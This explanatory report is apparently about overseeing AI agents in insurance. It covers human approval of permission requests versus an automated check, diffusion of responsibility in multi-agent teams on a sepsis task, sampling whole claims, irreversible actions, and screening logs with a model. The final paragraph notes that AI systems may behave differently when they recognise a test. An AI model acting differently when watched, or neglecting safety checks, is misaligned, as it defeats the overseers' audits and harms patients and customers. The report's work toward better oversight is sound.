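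By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate could be appropriate. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands through an automated check.

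| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

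Anthropic sells the product and wanted to replace the requests with the automated check, which it did for new sessions on several plans from August 14. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than developers protecting their own files. Real users may do better than 13.6%, though probably not well enough to make approving every step a strong safeguard.

People pay more attention when the agent asks about a larger decision. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound but not what the user wanted. Still, an insurer will probably get more thought from its staff by asking one question about a whole claim than by asking them to approve seven steps. It can also save their attention for the most important cases. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes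 an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed, but personally reviews all work that affects other teams.

### When no agent feels responsible for the result

Allianz and AIG divide work among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested how this affects safety. In one task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least

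**(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient**

The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to favor. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and typically repeated each setup about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

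Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or fix the harm they found, and often kept to their own part of the job. Statistically, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. The pattern also appeared when agents built a news recommender, but it explained the gap less well there.

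Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. In the best remedy, the project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level of safety on the sepsis task, but on the news task it closed only part of the gap for one model.

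All five models came from Anthropic. The researchers chose tasks with conflicting goals, so teams may do better on ordinary claims. Results on one task are also a poor guide to results on another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on the news task.

An insurer can't assume that an agent assigned to audit or criticize the others will catch what they miss. Suppose Nemo's weather agent correctly finds no storm at a customer's address, but the customer lost power because a line came down two suburbs away. Every agent could do its job properly and the claim would still look false. An agent responsible for the whole claim would have a reason to check whether the power had gone out.

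### Choosing what to sample

A life insurer that uses random holdouts compares the model's decision on each case with an underwriter's. Nemo can still be checked this way because each claim leads to one recommendation. A claims handler could decide a random sample of claims from the original evidence, without seeing the agents' summary, and the insurer could compare those decisions with Nemo's recommendations.

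An agent with more freedom might settle one claim in 10 actions and the next in 110, including emails, document requests and payments. If it handles 900 claims with 10 actions each and 100 with 110 each, the longer claims are 10% of the claims but 55% of the actions, so a random sample of actions would mostly show how the agent handles unusual claims. Anthropic had the same problem with its customers' agents. It could see single actions but had no reliable way to join them into sessions, so agents that took many steps had more weight in its sample.

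Checking single actions can also miss how errors build up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. An insurer should therefore sample whole claims, and count short and long ones separately. The sampling mathematics from life insurance still applies, but the reviews take longer. Reviewing 300 long claims at two hours each would take one reviewer 100 working days.

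### Actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent's actions may be harder to reverse than the errors of earlier insurance models. A life insurer can sometimes rescind a policy after an audit, and Australian insurers could refund the missing discounts, but an agent may send money to a fraudster or tell a customer that a claim has failed. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. If an agent took 50 actions per claim at that rate, about a third of claims would include at least one irreversible action.

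Checking a sample afterward would come too late for these actions, and halting the agent, as Connecticut has proposed, would not recover a payment. An insurer can require approval before the agent takes these actions. With 10,000 claims and 50 actions per claim, a reviewer would get about 4,000 requests, compared with 500,000 if every action needed approval. Claude Code's automated check has a similar list of actions that Anthropic designed it never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. It also goes back to asking the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

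### Frequent updates and shared faults

Validators may take weeks to check a model, and the developer may have changed it by then. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic published tests of coding agents, using the versions available on July 17. It noted that OpenAI had released a new version of one tool the week before, which could change the results. An insurer that buys its model from a developer faces the same problem. SR 26-2, the new US bank guidance, does not cover agents.

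Quick checks can keep up with this pace. An insurer could save a few hundred old claims with agreed answers and test the agents on them after every update. Evidence that takes years to arrive is much less useful, because the deaths that would show whether an underwriting agent was right may come long after the insurer has replaced it.

One model update can also affect many parts of the business at once. Allianz (2026) has registered more than 900 AI use cases worldwide, and one model may serve many of them. If 50 uses rely on the same model, a fault in a new version could reach all 50 on the same day.

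Copies of a model are also poor checks on one another because they are likely to make the same mistakes, while two underwriters often make different ones. Allianz does not disclose whether Nemo's seven agents run on the same model. If they do, ordinary software that looks up the official weather record would be a better second check than another agent.

One advantage of shared faults is that a small team can find them with few tests. If the weather agent always confuses two suburbs, one well-chosen test claim will expose the fault, just as recalculating one premium would have exposed IAG's cup.

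### Where agents are easier to check

Agents can leave a much fuller record than people do. One Australian insurer had no recorded reason for most of its manual price changes, whereas Suncorp's design sends a trace of each agent's work to a central platform in real time. Business staff can look up why the agents made a decision, and the safety team can check whether controls work, but even a complete trace can't show whether a customer's food really spoiled. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to trigger human review. It also warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

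An insurer can also give an agent the same claim repeatedly, in a copy of the system that can't send real payments. An underwriter would remember the file, but the agent can start fresh each time. Rerunning each of 100 claims 30 times would amount to a large noise audit and take little staff time. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) scores agents on how often they succeed in every one of several attempts. This measure is demanding, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would get five out of five only 59% of the time if its errors were independent. In the same tests, two smaller OpenAI models, now outdated, invented insurance products in 58–66% of their attempts at a recommendation task.

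Reruns can also show what influences a decision. If an insurer changes only how long the customer has held a policy and the agent offers a different price, loyalty affects the price. But reruns don't reveal a consistent mistake, because an agent that gives the same wrong answer 30 times out of 30 looks reliable.

Software can also read every log before a person does. Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each agent's transcript and answer five yes-or-no questions, with a quotation to support each yes. Suppose an insurer does this for 10,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and the software flags 89% of the wrong ones and 2% of the others. Staff would have 287 claims to read. At 15 minutes each, that is 72 hours of work, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000. (The 89% comes from Anthropic's test with clearly dangerous commands, so the software would probably catch fewer subtle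 mistakes about coverage.)

The software would miss 11 wrong claims among the 9,713 it did not flag. A random sample of 300 would have a 71% chance of containing none of the 11, so the insurer would learn only that such misses are fairly rare. It could measure them faster by planting known errors in the logs. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a system that recognizes a test may behave differently, which weakens any audit it can detect.
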